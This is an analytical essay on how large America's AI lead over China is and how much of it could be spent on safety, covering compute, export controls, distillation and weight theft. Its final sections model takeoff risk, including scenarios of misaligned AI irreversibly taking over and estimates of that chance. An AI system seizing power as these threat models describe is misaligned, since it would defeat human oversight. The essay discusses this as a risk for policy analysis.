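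The reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how much a single release can move opinion. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest American models in a test of web-interface coding. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, pointed out that one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was only seven days older. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind overall, with four months as the minimum. By mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one widely used ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

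| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, many skills | 4 (6 on the stricter standard) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber | 4–7 |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open and closed models, 17 benchmarks | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
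| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6–7 |

A reasonable estimate from these figures is a lead of six to eight months in general capability. The shortest lags come from lenient standards, public tests or a single skill, and the private tests suggest a longer lag. The estimate could easily be off by two months in either direction.

### Comparing compute

The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in test scores. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put the United States' share of total AI compute at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave a ratio of 10 to 1, which it equated with a lead of one to two years. That conversion assumes that a model's quality depends mainly on compute. The gap in test scores is only months, so Chinese companies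 must be getting part of their progress from something other than compute.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published in October by the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest attempt to connect compute with the buffer argument. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether America's lead is large enough to allow it. Pacing could mean, for instance, capping the compute that laboratories use for research and development while they continue to deploy AI. He concludes that the lead is probably large enough, because America's real advantage is a multi-year lead in compute rather than a lead of a few months in research.

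Parrack starts from national totals, which give the United States about 9 times as much compute as China. That ratio overstates the American advantage in any one research project, because several companies divide the American total. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart.

Parrack estimates that the American laboratory, with 3.5 times the compute, does research about 1.9 times as fast when the two sides' AI systems are equally capable. A laboratory can use extra chips to run more experiments at once and, increasingly, more AI researchers. Research speed rises less than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and extra researchers duplicate work. The estimate is close to the square root of 3.5, so the rest of this section uses a square-root rule to estimate research speed at other compute ratios.

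If Parrack is right, slowing down shortens the lead by less than it does in Amodei's example. There, six months of safety work shortens the lead by six months because both sides otherwise advance at the same pace. But a leader that is 1.9 times as fast can run at just over half speed without its lead shrinking. On the 3.5-to-1 estimate, an American laboratory could match its rival's research compute with 29 per cent of its own and use the rest for safety and security. If it used twice as much compute for research as its rival, it would have 43 per cent left, and by the square-root rule its research would be about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's.

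The recent record gives some reason to doubt Parrack's figure. If American laboratories had been doing research 1.9 times as fast, with no copying, China's backward-looking lag would have grown by almost six months a year. Epoch found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, while the lag AISI measured in cyber capabilities shrank. However, the WeirdML team finds a growing gap since January 2025. Parrack's figure may also describe late 2026, when AI systems do more of the research, better than earlier years.

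Copying is probably a large part of the explanation. Astral Codex Ten notes that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen. Anthropic says Chinese models are close because of talent, evasion of export controls and large-scale distillation, though it has a commercial interest in stricter rules on the last two. A follower that copies half of what the leader discovers can keep up without matching the leader's research speed. Ways of saving compute help the follower catch up only if they help it more than they help the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a technique.

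### Could the compute advantage fail?

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute while the United States cannot, export controls might fail, or the United States might accidentally fall behind.

His ratios allow a rough estimate of what pooling compute could do. If China's total compute is 1 unit, America's is 9. Assuming for illustration that the leading American laboratory has a tenth of the American total, it has 0.9 units, and its Chinese counterpart, at 3.5 to 1, has about 0.26. If China gathered half of its compute into one project, the American laboratory's advantage would fall from 3.5 to 1.8, and its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese project's. If the United States also pooled half of its compute, the ratio would rise to 9 to 1, and American research would be about three times as fast.

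Pooling would leave China with less compute for running AI in its economy and armed forces. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 units to 0.5). He also says that each American frontier laboratory could match the Chinese effort with a small fraction of its own compute. In the example above, a laboratory would need more than half, so his reply depends on how America's compute is divided among its companies. It is also less reassuring to someone who thinks the most capable system will decide the contest, regardless of how many copies of a weaker one the other side can run.

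A lead that rests on chips depends on the policy that keeps them from the rival. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the compute that the United States and China would each add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and with large legal sales of advanced chips it would fall to about 2. In one scenario with aggressive exports, China would add more than the United States. These ratios compare new compute rather than each country's total, which would change more slowly.

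The third objection, that a country could lose its lead by accident, depends on whether a country with more compute could recover in time. That is easier to judge after working out how much of the lead is usable.

### Why a month can mean more later

A lead can stay the same length in months while the gap in capability grows. One measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Scaling01 puts the doubling time of this horizon for software engineering at about four months. If the follower is *L* months behind on the same path and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the leader's horizon is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's.

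If the task horizon doubles every four months, a leader who is eight months ahead has a horizon four times as long as the follower's. The leader might manage 16-hour tasks while the follower manages 4-hour ones. Four months later the figures would be 32 and 8 hours. The difference would have doubled from 12 hours to 24, but the ratio would be unchanged. If progress accelerates until the horizon doubles every two months, an eight-month lead becomes a factor of 16.

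The follower can therefore narrow the gap in months while falling further behind in capability. With a two-month doubling time, a six-month lead is a factor of eight, whereas an eight-month lead used to be a factor of four. Mowshowitz made this point about Kimi K3, writing that it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now".

Acceleration also increases the growth that a delay forgoes. A three-month pause gives up about a 1.7-fold increase in the horizon when it doubles every four months, and about a 2.8-fold increase when it doubles every two. The calculation also assumes that the follower will accelerate on the same schedule. A follower with less compute and weaker AI researchers might accelerate more slowly, and the lead would then grow when measured in months too. Anthropic expects something like this, with a compute advantage "compounding"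 into better algorithms and then into a lasting lead.

### From measured to usable lead

The table below shows the usable lead from two starting points. The first column starts from CAISI's eight months. The second starts from 18 months, the midpoint of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks America might secure by 2028 with tighter controls. The deductions are illustrative and do not come from any source.

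| | Lead of 8 months | Lead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −2 | −2 |
| Theft of model weights | −3 | −3 |
| Reserve for surprise | −2 | −2 |
| **Usable lead** | **1** | **11** |

The two-month allowance for measurement error is about the difference between CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The deduction for theft is based on a scenario in which China steals a model three months ahead of anything it could have built by then. The reserve covers an unexpected advance by the rival, such as a better training method.

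A leader with eleven usable months can safely spend the six that Amodei used as an example, but a leader with one cannot. If the lead is Epoch's four months, the deductions exceed it by three months, leaving nothing to spend.

Subtracting every loss in full is cautious, since they may not all happen. A leader that puts the chance of theft at one in three might deduct one month for it instead of three, which raises the usable lead in the first column from one month to three. But if it spends all three months and the theft happens, it will have only the months set aside for the other two deductions to cover the loss, and it may need those for something else.

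Theft is also hard to subtract as a fixed number of months, because a thief might take the leader's best model and erase the whole lead, whether it was eight months or 18. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much or all of it overnight by copying models, weights or algorithms. A leader with poor security may therefore have no usable lead.

The reserve for surprise is the hardest deduction to settle. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that more was always better. She thinks this is partly psychological, because officials keep finding new Chinese strengths that might cancel the lead. A reserve that grows with every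 new worry would use up any lead, so a government that means to spend some of its lead has to set the reserve's size in advance.

A compute advantage lets the leader recover if it gets these deductions wrong. If China stole the best American model and drew level, it would still have to run and improve that model with far fewer chips. On Parrack's estimate, an American laboratory would do 1.9 months' worth of its rival's research every month, gaining 0.9 months of lead. Starting from level, it would need about nine months to rebuild an eight-month lead. If it had fallen two months behind, it would catch up in a little over two months. With an advantage of only 1.3, as in the pooling example, catching up would take almost seven months, and rebuilding the full lead from level would take more than two years.

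Those times assume that the theft happens only once and that both sides' AI systems do equally good research. If a rival were ahead, its AI systems would do better research, which would offset some of its shortage of chips, especially during takeoff. The main weakness of relying on compute to recover is therefore that it may take too long. If a lead of a few months can be militarily decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, the rival could act on its advantage before the leader's extra chips closed the gap.

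## Keeping the rival from catching up

A follower that is short of chips can stay close to the leader by using the leader's technology. Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent American chips, and they train their own models on the answers of American ones. Spies can also steal a model's weights or the methods behind it. The United States has put most of its effort into restricting access to chips and has largely left American companies to protect their own models.

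### Making and buying chips

Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The chip limits affect what Chinese companies can use now, and the machine limits affect what Chinese factories can produce later. Much of the equipment comes from allied countries, so Washington has offered exemptions to those that adopt matching controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. China can still buy some of this equipment, and the Dutch manufacturer ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

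China still produces little AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, will produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The estimate allows for stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

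Chinese companies use much more compute than these figures suggest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the chips available to them and estimated a total equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s (plausible range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's compute. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated the total from the computing that Chinese companies do and reached almost the same number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips, found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smuggling and renting probably account for much of the difference, although the two counts use different methods.

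Smugglers usually send chips through a third country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but other evidence also suggests smuggling. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

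China has also been able to buy some advanced chips legally. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, and a rule followed in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States and carried a 25 per cent tariff. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers.

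*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so on ChinaTalk's estimate three million of them would roughly double China's supply.

Far fewer chips arrived. Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and around 600,000 H200s, equal to about a fifth of China's existing compute, were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, without explaining why. Washington still permitted the sales, so American law was not keeping the chips out. Trump has since suggested that the more advanced Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm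 embrace, fragile truce*.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could often rent chips it was not allowed to buy. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the supplier sent the customer no hardware, software or technology.

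The House of Representatives tried to change this with the Remote Access Security Act, which it passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign access to controlled chips over the internet, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. It has not become law, but BIS went ahead without it and issued an interim rule that took effect on 19 November.

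Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at about 750 H100s, whereas large American data centres use hundreds of thousands of chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that an operator also can't avoid the rule by training a model itself and giving it to a Chinese company. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

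The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China had been $2.4 billion a quarter, so rented chips may have been a much larger source of compute for Chinese companies than legal purchases. But the forecast covers the whole rule, including new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and some of the lost sales would have served non-Chinese customers.

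The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works, and it may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and that it is unclear whether existing law allows everything in the rule. The limit applies separately to each data centre or group of linked centres, so a Chinese company could still rent small amounts of computing power in many places. This would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for running smaller ones.

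Congress may soon strengthen export controls on China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three bills. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, the Match Act would compel allies to stop selling chip-making equipment to China, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. The White House has added provisions on overseas data centres. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to include all three bills in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. They were not yet law, and in 2025 Nvidia's lobbying had helped remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

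### Copying a model's answers

To distil a stronger model, a company has to ask it a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The company then gets part of the benefit of experiments that the stronger model's developer paid for, without repeating them. Distillation can bring a follower closer to the models it can question, but the follower can't distil a system that the leader keeps in-house.

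Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a company trying to detect copying has to recognise patterns across many accounts. The figures show that distillation happens on a large scale, but they don't measure how many months of progress it provides.

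Companies can check who their customers are, block suspicious accounts and warn each other about new methods. Anthropic wants the government to make this sharing easier and Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal. By May 2026 the White House had published a memo on the problem, and a bill had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously. The evidence that these defences work is thin and consists mainly of the November press reports, mentioned earlier, that Chinese companies were finding American models harder to copy.

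Chip controls may also limit distillation. Anthropic argues that a laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, since it still has to train a model on the answers it collects. But distillation needs much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch, so a shortage of chips also makes copying more attractive.

### Stealing the model itself

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the results of the whole training run. Thieves can also take models that the developer has not released, which makes theft more dangerous to a cautious leader than distillation. If a company holds back its best system for six months of safety work, competitors can't distill it during that time because they can't query it, but a spy can still steal the weights.

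To prevent this, a company can restrict how many employees can access the weights, keep the file encrypted and limit how much data can leave its servers. The data limit helps because the file is far larger than the text a model normally sends to users. Methods are harder to protect because an engineer can remember a training technique and take it to another employer, or describe it to a foreign government.

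The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category for model weights, which a November 2026 rule removed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The removal makes little difference to theft, because the government had never enforced the earlier rule and a licence requirement would not have stopped a spy. A company's own security remains the main defence.

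A company can't easily tell whether that security works. If it finds no evidence of theft, it may have stopped every attempt or missed one, so the lack of evidence is a poor basis for spending most of its lead.

### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, loopholes remain or the government has relaxed the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic says acting now may make it possible to "lock in" the longer lead.

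The paper bases its case on compute. It says that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, citing an analysis of the two companies' product plans that it does not name in the text. The source is probably the Council on Foreign Relations study, which compares the same companies and calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI reached a similar figure for 2026, so the claim about Huawei does not depend on one study. But the comparison covers only what the two companies will manufacture, and Chinese laboratories also use chips from abroad.

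Anthropic also says that with stronger restrictions America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It attributes this figure only to "one study", so its origin is unclear. Parrack puts the current national ratio at about nine to one. If the two figures count compute in the same way, which they may not, tighter controls would mostly preserve America's advantage rather than greatly enlarge it.

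Anthropic provides good evidence that China makes few advanced chips and that its labs rely on foreign ones. It also claims that compute leads to better algorithms, and from there to a lasting lead, which is plausible, but it doesn't measure the effect. It gives no calculation to show that a compute advantage would produce a lead of 12 or 24 months.

Parrack's estimate allows a rough check. If an American laboratory does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, the Chinese one makes about 0.53 months of American progress each month on its own. For the lag to stay constant, the other 0.47 months must come from elsewhere. Suppose it all comes from copying, and America begins 2027 with an eight-month lead.

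| How much copying stops in January 2027 | Lead in January 2028 | Lead in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 8 months |
| Half | 11 months | 14 months |
| All | 14 months | 19 months |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's target is achievable, but the lead reaches 12 months by the start of 2028 only if most of the copying stops almost immediately. Tighter chip controls could lengthen the lead further by slowing China's own research. But if Chinese laboratories keep up mainly through their own talent, stopping distillation and theft would add much less than the table suggests.

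ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of holding its beliefs on faith and ignoring evidence against them. The charge is too harsh when applied to Anthropic's claims about Huawei's output, because independent researchers agree with them. It is fairer when applied to the 12-to-24-month lead, which Anthropic's paper presents as a policy goal without showing how tighter controls would produce it.

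### The case against the controls

Banning sales of American chips to China gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese ones, and their orders help pay for better factories. This worry contributed to the H200 decision. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials seem to have concluded that selling an older chip could slow China's push for independence while the best chips stayed out of reach. Chinese manufacturers have also surprised American officials before. The original controls were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres (a smaller number means a more advanced process). But in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts.

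Anthropic replies that Beijing began its main chip programmes years before the controls. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 supports this, since the government wants a domestic industry even when American chips are available. Making one advanced phone processor is also much easier than making AI chips in the quantities a frontier laboratory needs. Huawei's reported target for 2025 was 400,000 AI chips, which Epoch AI judged too few for training at the frontier in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

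The objection becomes stronger with time. Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease as production grows through 2030, although Chinese chips would still be weaker than Nvidia's. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 controls as a wager that time and innovation were on America's side. If AI's critical period comes by 2030, as Amodei expects, the controls will probably last long enough for the buffer argument to work. If it comes in the late 2030s, the controls may have helped create a stronger rival by then.

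Critics also argue that better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. CSIS says that American officials underestimated how far Chinese companies could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, even though this is very inefficient. A lab with little compute has more reason to look for ways to save it. Anthropic answers that finding such savings takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments.

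Neither side has settled how much of China's progress comes from efficiency and how much from copying. The split matters for policy because the United States can restrict copying but can't prevent Chinese researchers from finding more efficient methods themselves.

Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories were short of compute partly because they had less capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the gap in compute would therefore exist even without controls.

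Weak enforcement is the most damaging objection, because the record supports it. Early rules relied heavily on how fast chips could exchange data. According to CSIS, manufacturers could understate this speed or sell chips that let the buyer adjust it later. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just within the limits. The government left remote access largely open for four years after the first controls. A leaky ban can be worse than a strict ban or no ban at all, since China still gets many of the chips and has a strong reason to develop replacements.

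Defenders of the controls can point to the November rule and the three bills as evidence that Washington is fixing the gaps in them. They also argue, reasonably, that poor enforcement is a reason to improve the controls rather than abandon them. But a leader deciding how many months of its lead it can use for safety work has to rely on the controls as they are. Washington went from refusing H200 sales to allowing them within weeks, and it could reverse itself again during a slowdown.

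### A slower leader also slows its followers

A follower that makes some of its progress by copying the leader advances more slowly when the leader gives it less to copy. A month of caution then shortens the lead by less than a month. This changes the earlier formula for how much lead is lost by slowing down.

Suppose that the follower normally keeps pace with the leader, and that a share *m* of its progress comes from copying. The leader then slows to a fraction *v* of full speed. The follower's own research continues at 1 − *m*, but its progress from copying falls to *mv*. Its total speed is 1 − *m* + *mv*, which exceeds the leader's speed by (1 − *m*)(1 − *v*). Over *T* months the leader loses

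(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)*T* months of lead, compared with (1 − *v*)*T* if there is no copying.

With *m* = 0.47, the figure inferred from Parrack's estimate, a six-month halt costs about 3.2 months of lead instead of six.

That is probably too optimistic, because a laboratory eight months behind still has eight months of American work to learn from when the leader stops. If each month it copies about 6 per cent of the remaining gap, the rate that would keep an eight-month lag constant in normal times, a six-month halt shortens the lead from eight months to about three. The leader loses five months instead of six, so the follower effect saves it only one month, mostly near the end of the halt.

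The evidence for either figure is weak, and the true saving could be close to zero. The value of *m* comes from subtracting one uncertain estimate of research speed from a lag that some researchers find steady and others find growing or shrinking. This method attributes to copying everything that Parrack's estimate does not explain, including efficient Chinese research and tests that overstate how good Chinese models are. The distillation figures can't correct this, because they count exchanges and don't measure how much a model learned from them.

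Even a large follower effect would not justify tolerating copying. During a halt, the follower's own research closes the gap by 0.53 months each month whether or not it can copy. But if it can't copy, the lead grows by 0.47 months for every month the leader runs at full speed, and the leader can spend those months later.

The size of the effect also depends on what the leader slows down. If a company stops training new models but keeps selling access to its best one, rivals can keep copying that model. If it instead delays releasing a new model, rivals have only older models to copy, while its own researchers can continue to study and improve the new one. The delay protects the lead only as long as nobody steals the new model's weights.

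## How many months to spend, and when

A leader that has measured and protected its lead still has to decide how much of it to spend on caution. The right amount depends on how much danger each extra month removes, which nobody has measured. Several researchers have offered guesses, and an economist has built one set of guesses into a model. The model can show how the value of a pause changes with its length, its timing and the speed of safety research.

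### Informed guesses

In 2025 Amodei imagined spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, and by September 2026 he was talking about an extra year or two. A government would also need to know how much that time would improve safety.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, puts the overall chance that misaligned AI systems seize power at around 40 per cent. He thinks the chance would be perhaps 20 per cent if Anthropic were three months ahead, which he regards as an optimistic case for the company. He thinks the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, but that such a lead is unlikely.

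Three months of caution probably don't explain the whole difference between 40 and 20 per cent, because the 40 per cent figure also covers futures in which a careless company leads or nobody has a lead.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, puts America's lead over China at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because China would have less to copy. The rough model of copying in the previous section gives a similar answer, about eleven months for an eight-month lead. On these estimates, the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down unilaterally.

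In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the same group's blog, Marsh ranks four plans. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and then spends it on alignment research done largely by AI. Marsh thinks this would be safer than Plan C, in which a concerned company tries to gain time by itself, or Plan D, in which companies race. He prefers Plan A, an international agreement that might stretch takeoff over ten years. The plans that allow more time rank higher, but they also differ in who is in charge and whether rivals cooperate, so the ranking can't show how much one extra month would help.

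### A model of takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to calculate how many months of a lead to spend on safety, and when. It models a leading AI project through takeoff, measuring the project's progress on a capability scale, *F*, that runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

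The project divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles its speed. Better AI also speeds up this research, which by the end of takeoff runs ten times as fast on the same compute.

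Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which remains useful as the systems improve. The hazard in any month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*).

The first term, *h*, is the danger of having a system of that capability in use. The second is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it disappears when progress stops. These correspond to Bostrom's state and step risks. Both terms tend to grow with capability, while safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level to e^(−1.03), or 36 per cent, of what it would otherwise be.

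A slower project knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it is exposed for longer to the risks of the systems it already has. Delay helps only if the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer exposure adds.

#### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In it, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. A safety-case regime, in which outside assessors with employee-level access to each company estimate its risk and the government sets a limit, lowers that chance to around 40 per cent while America stays ahead of China. The forecasters say they are highly uncertain and give the numbers only "for the sake of example".

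Gan relates the chance of catastrophe to hazard by adding up the monthly hazards over the takeoff. If the total is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75 per cent chance corresponds to a total of 1.386. Gan then treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and chooses the rate of safety learning that brings the chance down to 40 per cent.

Gan notes that Greenblatt's 2025 post on his Plans A to D also gives 75 per cent, for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a lower figure, 25 per cent, for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan uses 25 per cent as a lower starting point.

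### What a pause buys

Suppose the project pauses capability research for *L* months at the start of takeoff while safety research continues. With *q* = e^(−0.0861*L*), the total hazard is about

1.386*q* + 0.027(1 − *q*).

The first part is the danger that remains after the pause. This danger shrinks as safety knowledge grows. The second part is the danger from using the existing system during the pause, which is small because the system at the start of takeoff is much less dangerous than later ones.

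The table applies the formula to three cases: learning at Gan's rate, learning at half that rate, and no learning during the pause. The full-speed risk is 75 per cent in each case. The results are calculations from an illustrative scenario, not forecasts.

| Length of pause | Gan's learning rate | Half that rate | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 72% | 74% | 75% |
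| 3 months | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| 6 months | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| 12 months | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| 24 months | 18% | 41% | 76% |

With Gan's learning rate, each month lowers the risk by about three percentage points in the first year and a little under two in the second. A leader with one usable month, as in the cautious calculation for an eight-month lead, could lower the risk only to 72 per cent. Eleven usable months would lower it to about 43 per cent.

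The same arithmetic gives a rough rule for when to stop pausing. Suppose the leader considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, and so cares only about both surviving and finishing first. The first month of pause raises the chance of survival from 25 to 28 per cent, a relative gain of about 12 per cent. That month is worth spending unless it reduces the leader's chance of finishing first by more than about a tenth of its current value. The relative gain falls to 4 per cent by the thirteenth month and 1.4 per cent by the twenty-fifth. A leader should therefore spend the early months readily and become more reluctant as its rival gets closer. If it considers defeat less bad than catastrophe, it should be willing to pause for longer.

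A lower starting risk makes each month less valuable. If full speed carries a 25 per cent risk, the same learning rate cuts it to 20 per cent after three months, 16 after six, 10 after twelve and 4 after twenty-four. The first month improves the chance of survival by only about 2 per cent. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how many months to spend, even if they agree on everything else.

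#### Why the table may be too optimistic

The 40 per cent figure for a 12-month pause is an input to the model, so it isn't evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk. Besides adding time, the regime in the original example would push companies to withdraw misbehaving models, choose safer but more expensive designs and watch their AI systems more closely. By treating the regime as a pause, Gan credits delay with the benefits of all these measures. Gan acknowledges that this is an assumption.

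The original example, in which three companies each incur a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month, gives some reason to think the assumption matters. At that rate, the total risk reaches 40 per cent after about 17 months, slightly less time than a full-speed takeoff takes. The 1 per cent is approximate, but it suggests that much of the improvement comes from making each month safer. In that case, companies would learn less from a pause alone than Gan's rate implies, and the column for half that rate may be more accurate.

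If researchers learn nothing during the pause, it only adds exposure, and the risk rises slowly. This could happen if alignment needs an idea that nobody has, or if the important faults appear only in systems that don't exist yet. *If Anyone Builds It* would imply something close to the last column. The table can't rule this out, because its learning rate is assumed rather than measured.

The table holds the full-speed risk at 75 per cent, but slower learning also makes an unpaused takeoff more dangerous. Gan calculates both effects together. With learning at three-quarters of the normal rate, the risk is 86 per cent at full speed and 60 per cent after a 12-month pause. With learning a quarter faster than normal, the figures are 63 and 25 per cent. A year's pause reduces the risk by 26 percentage points in the slower case and 38 in the faster one, so a leader gains more from waiting when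 safety research is going well.

#### Compute that keeps growing

In the table, compute also stops growing during the pause. A real company would probably keep installing chips, so its research would run faster after the pause than before it. After 12 months it would have four times as much compute, enough to double the speed of capability research. By Gan's equations, the takeoff would then last about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause would delay its end by only about five months.

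The faster takeoff gives researchers less time to learn at each level of capability. If the leader keeps building data centres during a twelve-month pause, so that its compute grows, the equations give a risk of about 52 per cent after the pause, compared with 40 per cent if compute stands still. But the growth in compute also means that the pause uses up less of the lead. If the rival keeps to its original schedule, the leader's lead at the finish shrinks by only about five months.

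A leader could also slow down throughout takeoff. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50 to 25 per cent of compute lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 22 and lowers the risk to about 66 per cent. If the leader can delay by 12 months, the best constant share is 7.7 per cent, which leaves a 47 per cent risk. Capability research slows by a much smaller proportion than the cut in its compute, because total compute keeps growing and experiments have diminishing returns.

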